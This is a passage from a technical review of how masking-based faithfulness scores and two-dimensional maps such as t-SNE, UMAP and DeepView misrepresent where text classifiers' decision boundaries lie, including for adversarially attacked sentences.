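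RoBERTa comes close to this, while BERT does nearly the reverse. One possible explanation is that a comment made up entirely of placeholders falls on the "toxic" side of BERT's boundary. Every comment labelled "not toxic", about 91 percent of the total, would then cross at some point, but the toxic ones need not. If none of the toxic comments crossed, about 9 percent of all comments would keep their label, which is the share that Crothers and colleagues found. They do not report the two classes separately, so this remains an inference. It also fits how late the crossings came, since on average two thirds of a comment had become placeholders before BERT's label changed.

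Anyone who used the fidelity score to choose the more interpretable model here would wrongly pick BERT, which apparently classifies placeholders as abuse. BERT scores 30.4 percent and RoBERTa 11.8, while a classifier that changed its label only for the toxic comments, once a tenth of each was masked, would score about 8. Crothers and colleagues propose calling the property "sensitivity to iterative masking" instead of fidelity, and note that a low score may be a sign of robustness.

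Neither class in SST-2 is defined by the absence of something, since a review needs some praise to count as positive. Still, a third of its sentences never crossed the decision boundary. Some may have started in the class that the model assigns to a row of placeholders, as the film review fragment perhaps did.

### Further from the training data

To measure how unusual masked texts become, Crothers and colleagues averaged each text's token vectors from the second-to-last layer, then averaged these text vectors over each dataset. They compared the average for intact texts with the average after masking about half of a typical text. For the climate tweets, the cosine distance between the two was 0.46 with BERT and 0.34 with RoBERTa, or angles of about 57 and 49 degrees. The vectors also varied less from text to text as placeholders replaced the words that had distinguished the texts.

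Short texts shift after fewer masked words than long ones do. The SST-2 sentences averaged 12 tokens and the Wikipedia comments 97. In two-dimensional maps, which can distort distances, masking two words moved the SST-2 sentences well away from the intact ones, while the Wikipedia comments hardly moved. Masking five words removes about 40 percent of a typical SST-2 sentence.

None of these distances measures how far a text is from the decision boundary, because the classification head does not read the averaged vectors. Crothers and colleagues suggest that many of the label changes may occur because masking moves texts away from the training data, particularly where masking should not alter the correct label. This could happen if the loss of variety makes texts from both classes converge on a region that the classifier assigns to one class. Recording the logit gap after every mask would have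 tested this directly.

### Masking attacked texts

Fidelity is usually much higher for texts that an attacker has altered. The table shows the scores for intact texts and for successful attacks by four programs.

| Dataset and model | Intact (%) | DeepWordBug (%) | TextFooler (%) | Genetic (%) | HotFlip (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, BERT | 49.1 | 69.0 | 87.9 | 79.8 | 77.1 |
| SST-2, RoBERTa | 45.5 | 68.0 | 77.4 | 56.7 | 57.6 |
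| Wikipedia, BERT | 30.4 | 70.3 | 74.1 | 78.9 | 79.3 |
| Wikipedia, RoBERTa | 11.8 | 42.3 | 53.3 | 51.1 | 53.5 |
| Civil Comments, BERT | 10.3 | 18.8 | 34.1 | 31.8 | 47.3 |
| Civil Comments, RoBERTa | 5.0 | 13.5 | 19.2 | 20.1 | 20.5 |
| climate tweets, BERT | 67.8 | 81.8 | 80.6 | 87.1 | 86.6 |
| climate tweets, RoBERTa | 72.2 | 55.2 | 73.1 | 51.9 | 47.9 |

TextFooler altered SST-2 sentences so that BERT mislabeled them. Crothers and colleagues had to mask only 12.1 percent of an altered sentence on average, or one or two words, before the wrong label disappeared. Because SST-2 has two classes, the label then returned to the original. At most 12.1 percent of the attacked sentences can have kept their label until the masking ended, compared with 35 percent of the intact ones.

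This could happen because attacked sentences sit just past the boundary, where a small change sends them back, or because the wrong label depends on a single word. Suppose replacing one word moves the made-up film review from 0.6 on one side of the boundary to 0.6 on the other. Masking the new word could undo the whole move, even though the attacked review was as far from the boundary as the original. Integrated gradients would rank that word highly, so it would be among the first removed.

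Masking words that the attacker had not changed would help distinguish the two explanations. A sentence just past the boundary should often return to its original class whichever word is masked, whereas one whose new class depends on the attacker's replacement word should return only when that word is masked. Crothers and colleagues did not run this comparison. They also included only successful attacks, which favours sentences that were already easy to flip.

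The climate tweets give some reason to favour reliance on particular words as the explanation. With RoBERTa, three of the four attacks lowered fidelity by 17 to 24 points, although closeness to the boundary should have raised it. Crothers and colleagues point out that this model already had the highest score on intact texts, so it probably relied on very few words. An attack that damages those words leaves no single misleading word to mask. Masking also cannot restore the missing words, and a tweet that has lost its main evidence may lie well inside another class. The dataset has more than two classes, so changing a tweet's label need not restore the original one.

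Crothers and colleagues then trained each model further on an equal mix of original and attacked texts to see whether this raised fidelity, as earlier work had suggested. On intact SST-2 sentences, the extra training made little difference, with fidelity scores between 42.0 and 49.9 percent. On intact Civil Comments, RoBERTa's fidelity rose from 5.0 percent to between 60.3 and 86.9 percent, depending on the attack.

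The model trained on HotFlip attacks had the highest of these scores, yet it scored 1.0 percent on comments altered by HotFlip. This may be because attacks on toxicity filters mostly disguise toxic comments as harmless, so training on them could teach a model that damaged text is toxic. Masking would then push intact, harmless comments into the "toxic" class, while attacked comments would already be there and would stay.

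### Comparing explanations, and comparing models

Deletion scores were meant to test explanations. If deleting words in the order given by one ranking changes a model's label sooner than using another ranking, the first presumably includes more of the words that matter near the top. Crothers and colleagues accept this use but object to comparing scores between models, which may respond differently to the same placeholders.

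Such comparisons would fail even if placeholders caused no trouble, as Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, show for a related score, the area over the perturbation curve. It masks the N words one after another and averages the drop in the model's output:

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x without its top i words)]

Even an explanation that ranks the words perfectly can score lower on a model that spreads its evidence over more words. For example, suppose one bag-of-words model gives its four words weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another uses 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, so both outputs start at 1. Removing the words from most to least important produces cumulative drops of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 in the first model, for an average score of 0.75. The drops in the second are 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an average of 0.90.

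Redundant words also lower the score. If either "great" or "liked" is enough to make a review positive, masking one has no effect unless the other is masked too. Edin and colleagues tried every masking order on 339 Yelp reviews of up to 12 words. The best achievable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first model and poor for the second.

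They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest values that any order of masking words can achieve. This often changed which model ranked higher but mostly preserved the ranking of explanation methods within a model. They suspect that scores based on label changes, such as fidelity, have the same flaw, because masking a few words is enough to change the label when a model relies on few words. However, rescaling does not make the masked inputs less strange.

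### Retraining on masked text

If a model has never seen masked text, one remedy is to train a new model on it. Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced this approach for images in 2019 as ROAR ("remove and retrain"). The experimenter masks the parts of every training example that the ranking marks as important, trains a new model on what is left and measures its accuracy. If the ranking is good, accuracy should fall further than it does after random masking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls this one of the more defensible tests, though computationally demanding, since every point on the accuracy curve requires training another model.

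*Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP* adapts the method to text and recomputes the ranking after each tenth of the tokens is removed, so "liked" can rank higher once "great" is gone. The score is 0 for a ranking no better than chance and 100 for one that removes all useful information at the first step. With RoBERTa, integrated gradients scored 32.9 on film reviews and 56.7 on SNLI. With a recurrent network on SNLI, it scored −13.9, worse than random masking. Some sentences may therefore fail to cross the boundary because the ranking missed the words that would have moved them.

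Masking can also reveal the label to a retrained model. If "bad" is important in negative reviews, the procedure masks it there but may leave it in positive ones. The new model can then learn that "bad" indicates a positive review.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, trace another distortion to words with negative scores. Suppose "market" raises the logit for world news by 0.5 and the logit for business news by 1.5. In a story about world news, the word counts against the label, so a procedure that removes the highest scores first leaves it in place. After the better clues are removed, a retrained model can still use "market" to recognise world news, which makes the original explanation look worse than it was.

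Their solution is to keep the top-ranked features, discard the rest and see how well the model can still learn. In the fastest version, they freeze the encoder and refit only the classification head. This uses a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training time, making it 100 times faster than full retraining. It is also easy to interpret geometrically, because the representations of the damaged inputs stay where they are and only the boundary moves. If a new boundary separates the classes well, the damaged inputs had kept the information that distinguishes the classes, even if many had ended up on the wrong side of the old boundary.

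Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, avoid the leak by fine-tuning a single copy of the model on inputs masked at random, so the masks contain no information about any explanation. They then test each explanation by masking a random selection of its top-ranked features, never masking a larger share of the input than in training. If the limit is 10 percent, a test on a 100-word review can mask at most 10 words, even if the explanation highlights 40. To check the method, they damaged good explanations by known amounts. F-Fidelity recovered the correct order better than earlier scores did on images, time series and text. Ordinary deletion scores sometimes rated completely random explanations above accurate ones.

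All these methods, except the last step of an ordinary deletion test, have the drawback of examining an altered model. Retraining from scratch measures what an architecture can learn from the remaining words, which may differ from how the original classifier responds to those words alone.

### Models that accept masks from the start

In *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023) fine-tune the deployed classifier itself to tolerate masked tokens. They leave half of each batch intact. For each example in the other half, they choose a masking rate between 0 and 100 percent and mask that share of its tokens at random.

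The new fine-tuning did not reduce RoBERTa's performance on intact text across 16 datasets, but training took roughly twice as long and sometimes failed to converge on two artificial tasks. When every token was masked, models with ordinary fine-tuning did worse than always guessing the most common class, while models with the new fine-tuning matched that baseline. A statistical test on the models' internal vectors usually flagged masked inputs as unfamiliar after ordinary fine-tuning but not after the new kind. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that such a test can miss a real difference.

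Their results on SST-2 show how sentences move when masked inputs are no longer unusual for the classifier. They compared several rankings by how far performance fell below the level under random masking, averaged over all masking rates. Subtracting the gap between random and complete masking, about 30 points, gives the last column.

| Ranking | Below random masking (points) | Below complete masking (points) |
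|---|---|---|
| size of the gradient | 12.2 | −17.9 |
| integrated gradients, with sign | 31.8 | 1.7 |
| leave-one-out, with sign | 51.6 | 21.5 |
| beam search | 56.4 | 26.3 |

With every word masked, the model can only guess. Under the two best rankings, performance averaged more than 20 points below that level, so a large share of the sentences must have crossed into the wrong class before their last words were masked. These rankings remove the words that favour the correct label first and leave the ones that count against it. For example, a positive review that praises a film's ending and complains about its opening loses the praise first. The remaining text is negative, so the review crosses the boundary. When the complaints are removed too, the model predicts the most common label, as it does for an empty input.

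Leave-one-out beat integrated gradients by 20 points, which suggests that the order Crothers and colleagues used was far from the quickest way to move a sentence across the decision boundary. The test somewhat favours leave-one-out, because both mask words, one to rank them and the other to judge the ranking. It favours beam search even more, because beam search optimises the test score itself.

Even an ideal model of this kind would bring every sentence to the boundary only if the classes were equally common. For the Wikipedia comments, it should give a blank comment a 90.84 percent probability of being "not toxic", which is a logit gap of 2.3 on the "not toxic" side. As they lose words, toxic comments should therefore cross the boundary, and the others should stop well short of it.

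Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) extended the idea to a larger model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. From the start of training, they taught Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to restore masked words. Inputs with missing words are therefore familiar to the model, and they use the change in a logit when a mask replaces a word as a direct measure of that word's importance. They consider this kind of test valid only if training included the altered inputs that the test uses. Steerling-8B generates text instead of assigning labels, so its results do not show how altered sentences would move relative to a classifier's decision boundary.

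Models without such training need a different remedy. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adapts soft masking to models that generate text from left to right. The method randomly erases parts of word embeddings, according to the words' importance, and controls how much information it removes. This is gentler than removing whole words, but a partly erased embedding doesn't correspond to any word, so the inputs may still be unfamiliar to the model.

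On brain scans, the logit correction by Sridhar and colleagues also improved the explanations from two common masking methods. But they train it to restore the label of the intact input, which is reasonable only when masking leaves most of the evidence in place. If masking removes every insult from a toxic comment, "toxic" is no longer the right label, and a correction that restored it would hide that the comment should have crossed the decision boundary.

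## What two-dimensional maps of sentence vectors show

Researchers often use scatterplots, with one dot per sentence, to show how altered sentences move. Some also draw the decision boundary. But a map reduces hundreds of dimensions to two, so the distance on it between a dot and the boundary is rarely proportional to the margin.

### How a map gets its boundary

An encoder turns each sentence into a vector, and a projection method gives each vector a position on a two-dimensional map. To draw the classifier's boundary, the software lays a fine grid over the map and uses an inverse projection to convert every grid point into a vector with the full number of dimensions. The classifier labels these vectors, and the software colours each grid point by its label, so the boundary appears where two colours meet. Wang and Telea (2024), in *Fundamental Limitations of Inverse Projections and Decision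 Maps*, call this kind of picture a decision map.

### What t-SNE and UMAP preserve

Two of the most popular projection methods, t-SNE and UMAP, try to keep close neighbours together. For each sentence i, t-SNE converts the distances to all other sentences into probabilities of being a neighbour:

P(j | i) = exp(−d_ij² / 2σ_i²) / Σ_k exp(−d_ik² / 2σ_i²)

Here d_ij is the distance between the vectors of sentences i and j, and σ_i sets the size of the neighbourhood. The method then moves the dots around the page until probabilities computed from their positions match the original ones as closely as possible. It doesn't use the classifier, so it doesn't necessarily preserve a sentence's distance to the decision boundary.

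Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025), in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably*, show how much distance information t-SNE loses. Adding the same amount C to every squared distance multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction that defines each probability by exp(−C / 2σ_i²). This factor cancels out, so the probabilities and the possible maps stay the same.

Suppose sentences with the same label are 1 apart, sentences with different labels are 3 apart, and every sentence is about 1.4 from the boundary. If each sentence moves in its own direction parallel to the boundary, every squared distance between sentences can increase by 100 while each sentence stays 1.4 from the boundary. The distances between sentences become 10.05 and 10.44. Each sentence's distance from the boundary is now about an eighth of the distance between sentences with different labels, down from almost half, but t-SNE can draw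 exactly the same two well-separated clusters.

Bergam and colleagues also prove that t-SNE cannot show extreme outliers. However far one vector is from the others, the gap between its dot and the group of other dots is at most about 3.3 times the width of that group, and in practice it seldom exceeded 0.2 times the width. A masked sentence that has moved far from the training data could therefore appear among ordinary sentences on the map.

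Adding sentences can also rearrange the map. Bergam and colleagues took RoBERTa vectors of 2,225 BBC news articles and added 220 artificial points designed to be the nearest neighbours of many articles. This could halve the map's silhouette score, which measures how well the topics separate. Adding 1,100 distant outliers did not weaken the clusters. Heavily shortened sentences might disrupt a map in the same way as the 220 points if their vectors gather in the middle of the data.

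UMAP has similar problems, though it was less sensitive to a single added point. In one comparison on biological data, its map still had clear clusters after the researchers almost eliminated the differences in distance, although the clusters changed places. This also limits what Crothers and colleagues' UMAP plots of masked sentences can show about distance.

*Ptolemy* (2026), which uses UMAP to map data analyses, advises readers to trust closeness between neighbours but not to assume that a pair twice as far apart is twice as unrelated. The relative positions of clusters are largely arbitrary in both methods, according to *Class Angular Distortion Index for Dimensionality Reduction* (2026). *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) reviewed published work and found that researchers commonly interpret the distances between clusters anyway.

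### DeepView's distance

In *DeepView*, Schulz, Hinder and Hammer (2019) incorporated the classifier into the projection by changing the distance that UMAP uses to arrange the dots. They developed the method for images, and Roberts and colleagues adapted it to BERT by applying it to the classification token's final vector.

To compare vectors x and y, DeepView places equally spaced points p₀ to p_n on the straight line between them and adds up the changes from each point to the next:

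d(x, y) = Σ_i [(1 − λ) × JS(f(p_{i−1}), f(p_i)) + λ × D(p_{i−1}, p_i)]

The function f gives the class probabilities at a point, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. D is a distance that does not depend on the classifier. Schulz and colleagues used straight-line distance for images, while Roberts and colleagues used cosine distance for text. The mixing weight λ ranges from 0, which uses only changes in the prediction, to 1, which uses only the cosine distance.

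Adding up changes along the line helps separate points that have the same label but lie in different regions. These points would look identical if DeepView compared only their probabilities, but the line between them passes through another class, and the sum includes the changes along the way. The ordinary distance keeps sentences with the same prediction from all landing on one point of the map.

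### What the mixing weight does

With λ at 0, two classes and a one-layer head, the distance between two sentences depends only on the classifier's confidence in each, because the score changes steadily along a straight line. Sentences classified with equal confidence therefore have no distance between them. Schulz and colleagues prove that this distance equals the one defined by Fisher information, up to a constant factor, so it grows fastest near the boundary and levels off further away. The made-up film review, with a margin of 0.6 and a score of 3.0, would be 0.40 from the boundary. Doubling its margin would increase that distance only to 0.52, and no sentence could be further away than 0.56.

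Cosine distance has a different weakness: it ignores the length of vectors. The reviews at (0.6, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.1) point in the same direction, so the cosine distance between them is zero. But their margins are 0.6 and 0.2, and the classifier is 95.3 percent confident that the first is positive and only 73.1 percent confident about the second. Therefore, no value of λ makes DeepView's distance proportional to the margin, even before UMAP projects the data into two dimensions.

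Roberts and colleagues tested several weights on maps of 250 sentences or sentence pairs, using seven language tasks. They compared a frozen encoder, encoders fine-tuned for a single task, and a multi-task encoder fine-tuned on all seven, with a separate head for each. One error measure is how often the label predicted from a dot's five nearest neighbours on the map differs from the classifier's label. The other is how often the label shown by the background colour at a dot differs from the classifier's label.

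| Encoder | Neighbour error, λ = 1 (%) | Neighbour error, λ = 0.8 (%) | Background error, λ = 1 (%) | Background error, λ = 0.8 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| frozen | 27 | 2 | 31 | 3 |
| fine-tuned | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| multi-task | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the frozen encoder, the map of SST-2 based on cosine distance looked almost random, and clear classes appeared only when the distance included changes in the prediction. Cosine distance was enough for the fine-tuned encoder because fine-tuning had already arranged the vectors by label. Roberts and colleagues therefore used a λ of 0.8 for frozen encoders and 1 for fine-tuned ones.

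The improvement for the frozen encoder comes partly from the method itself, because a distance based on predictions groups sentences with the same prediction. Both measures also use only labels, so a map could score perfectly on both and still put a barely positive review further from the boundary than a strongly positive one.

### The background between the dots

DeepView's inverse projection turns a position on the page into a weighted average of stored vectors, with the most weight on those plotted nearest to it. The classifier then labels the average. The background's hue shows the label and its intensity shows the classifier's certainty, so uncertain areas look pale.

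The average of sentence vectors usually doesn't correspond to a real sentence. Suppose a positive review and a negative review are each 0.6 from the boundary, on opposite sides. Halfway between them on the map, an equal blend of their vectors lies exactly on the boundary. A pale band therefore appears between two clusters even if no sentence has a vector near the boundary. The band's width depends on how much the map has stretched that part of the space.

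The background is also less reliable away from the dots. Schulz and colleagues found that, for an image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the background matched the classifier's labels for 99.5 percent of the images used to fit the inverse projection but only 83.3 percent of other images. For pictures of clothing, the figures were 98.6 and 95.0 percent. Roberts and colleagues checked the background only at the positions of sentences.

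Wang and Telea examined DeepView and two other methods and found that the vectors behind a map form a two-dimensional surface in the full space. Around a grid point, DeepView's vectors varied in 2.2 dimensions on average, even for data that varied in dozens. The boundary on a map is therefore only the line where this surface cuts the real boundary. For a two-class BERT classifier with a one-layer head, the real boundary has 767 dimensions, and the map shows a curve within it.

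The nearest point on the real boundary is usually off the surface. So even if a map distorted nothing, the distance from a sentence on the surface to the drawn boundary would be at least as large as the margin. Wang and Telea add that none of the three methods tries to sample the space close to the real boundary, where both claims about altered sentences need the most detail.

The cut can also change how regions appear to connect. Schulz and colleagues mapped 300 CIFAR-10 images and one adversarial example, a ship that the network classified as a car. The adversarial example sat in a small "car" island surrounded by "ship", and they describe this island as a pocket. It could instead be a cross-section of a large "car" region that connects with the other "car" areas outside the mapped surface. Paiton and colleagues measured the boundary and found it close to images in many directions, which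 makes this explanation more likely.

### One attacked review among 5,000

Roberts and colleagues used DeepView to look for an adversarial example in SST-2. They sampled 5,000 sentences from the training and validation sets and added one negative sentence to which an attacker had appended a random web address. They used the multi-task BERT model as the classifier and set λ to 1, so the predictions affected the colours of the dots but not their positions.

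The map had two noticeably pale areas. The researchers zoomed in on the larger one and read the sentences there, starting on the left, where the background was palest. The fifth was the attacked sentence. They also found an ordinary SST-2 sentence with errors resembling those of a typo-based attack.

Five sentences picked at random would have included the attacked one only about 0.1 percent of the time, so the map narrowed the search. The case shows that an attacked sentence can land in an area of low confidence, as the claim about adversarial examples predicts, but not how often this happens. Roberts and colleagues do not say whether the model mislabelled the sentence, so it may never have crossed the boundary. They also do not report the sentence's margin or the model's confidence on it, which could differ from the certainty shown in the background around it.

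A simpler method to compare with the map would have been to sort all 5,001 sentences by the classifier's confidence and read the least certain first. If the attacked sentence had also been near the top of that list, the map would have added little. Neither method would easily find attacked sentences that the classifier mislabels with high confidence.

### Paraphrases on top of their originals

Other maps seem to show that attacked sentences hardly move at all. Kassem and Saad (2024), in *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, trained a language model to write paraphrases that confuse a classifier. The reward for each paraphrase was

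0.5 × (1 − probability of the correct label) + 0.5 × mutual implication

Mutual implication measures how strongly the original and the paraphrase entail each other. One review changed from "william shatner as a pompous professor is the sole bright spot" to "the only bright spot of the movie is william shatner in a pompous professor".

Kassem and Saad drew t-SNE maps of random samples from SST-2 and four other datasets. On the SST-2 map, the paraphrases mostly overlapped the original sentences. They conclude that a small change in meaning is enough to mislead the classifier.

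The vectors on these maps come from a separate embedding model, all-MPNet-Base-v2, which measures similarity of meaning. Overlap on the maps suggests that the paraphrases resemble the originals in meaning. But the classifier under attack uses different vectors, and those may still have crossed its decision boundary, as in the attacks that Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari analyse. The maps don't show this boundary, and drawing it would not have helped, because the classifier's head does not work on the embedding model's vectors.

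The changes were not especially small even in the embedding model's space. Kassem and Saad report average cosine similarities of 58 to 73 percent between SST-2 sentences and their paraphrases, depending on the classifier under attack. For BERT the figure was 67 percent, an angle of about 48 degrees, whereas Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's budget of 0.25 allows only about 14 degrees. The dots can still overlap because t-SNE uses relative distances, and an unrelated review may be even further from the original sentence than its paraphrase is.

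Some of the paraphrases probably never crossed the boundary either. A paraphrase can earn the reward by lowering the classifier's confidence without changing the label, and the classifiers still labelled 35 to 42 percent of the paraphrases in the attacked test sets correctly. Human readers judged that only 72 percent of 36 sampled SST-2 paraphrases kept the original sentiment, so some of the classifiers' apparent errors may have been correct labels.

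### Slices and true margins

A slice avoids the distortions of a projection. Paiton and colleagues chose two perpendicular directions from an image and classified points on the slice, the plane through that image containing both directions. Each point within the valid pixel range is an actual image, and distances are drawn to scale. However, the plane contains very few of the dataset's other images, so a slice can show the surroundings of one image but not how the whole dataset lies relative to the boundary.

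A similar plane could pass through a sentence's vector, the vector of its attacked version and the nearest point on the boundary. With two classes and a one-layer head, the boundary would be a straight line on the plane, and the margins of both vectors would be correct. Most other points on the plane would not correspond to any sentence, but this would not affect the margins.

Such a classifier also allows a two-dimensional map that shows every sentence's exact distance from the boundary. One axis is the signed distance, and the other is any direction parallel to the boundary, such as the one in which the sentences vary most. The boundary appears as a straight line where the signed distance is zero. The map leaves out the other 766 directions. With more than two classes, each pair of classes needs its own map, and a curved boundary requires a numerical search for the distance.

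Newer tools make decision maps more flexible without solving this problem. *MultiInv* (Blumberg, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes decision maps from multidimensional scaling, a projection that emphasises overall distances more than t-SNE and UMAP do. *LCIP* (Wang, Dennig and colleagues, 2026) lets users move the surface behind the map. A neural network stores what the projection lost as 16 extra numbers per item, and a slider changes these numbers to pull part of the surface towards a chosen item. The paper demonstrates this on images. With sentence vectors, a user could pull the surface towards an attacked sentence, but the map would still show only one surface at a time.

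To test whether attacked sentences land just across the boundary, a map should use the vector that the classification head reads and give each sentence's true margin before and after the attack. It should include failed attacks and use many sentences chosen in advance. To test whether shortened sentences drift towards the boundary, a map should show the whole path from the full sentence to the empty input, because the two ends alone would not show whether a sentence approached the boundary and then turned back.

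For shortened sentences, a line graph would work better than a map. It could plot the signed distance against the number of words removed, with one line per sentence. The made-up review's line would fall twice and then climb most of the way back.
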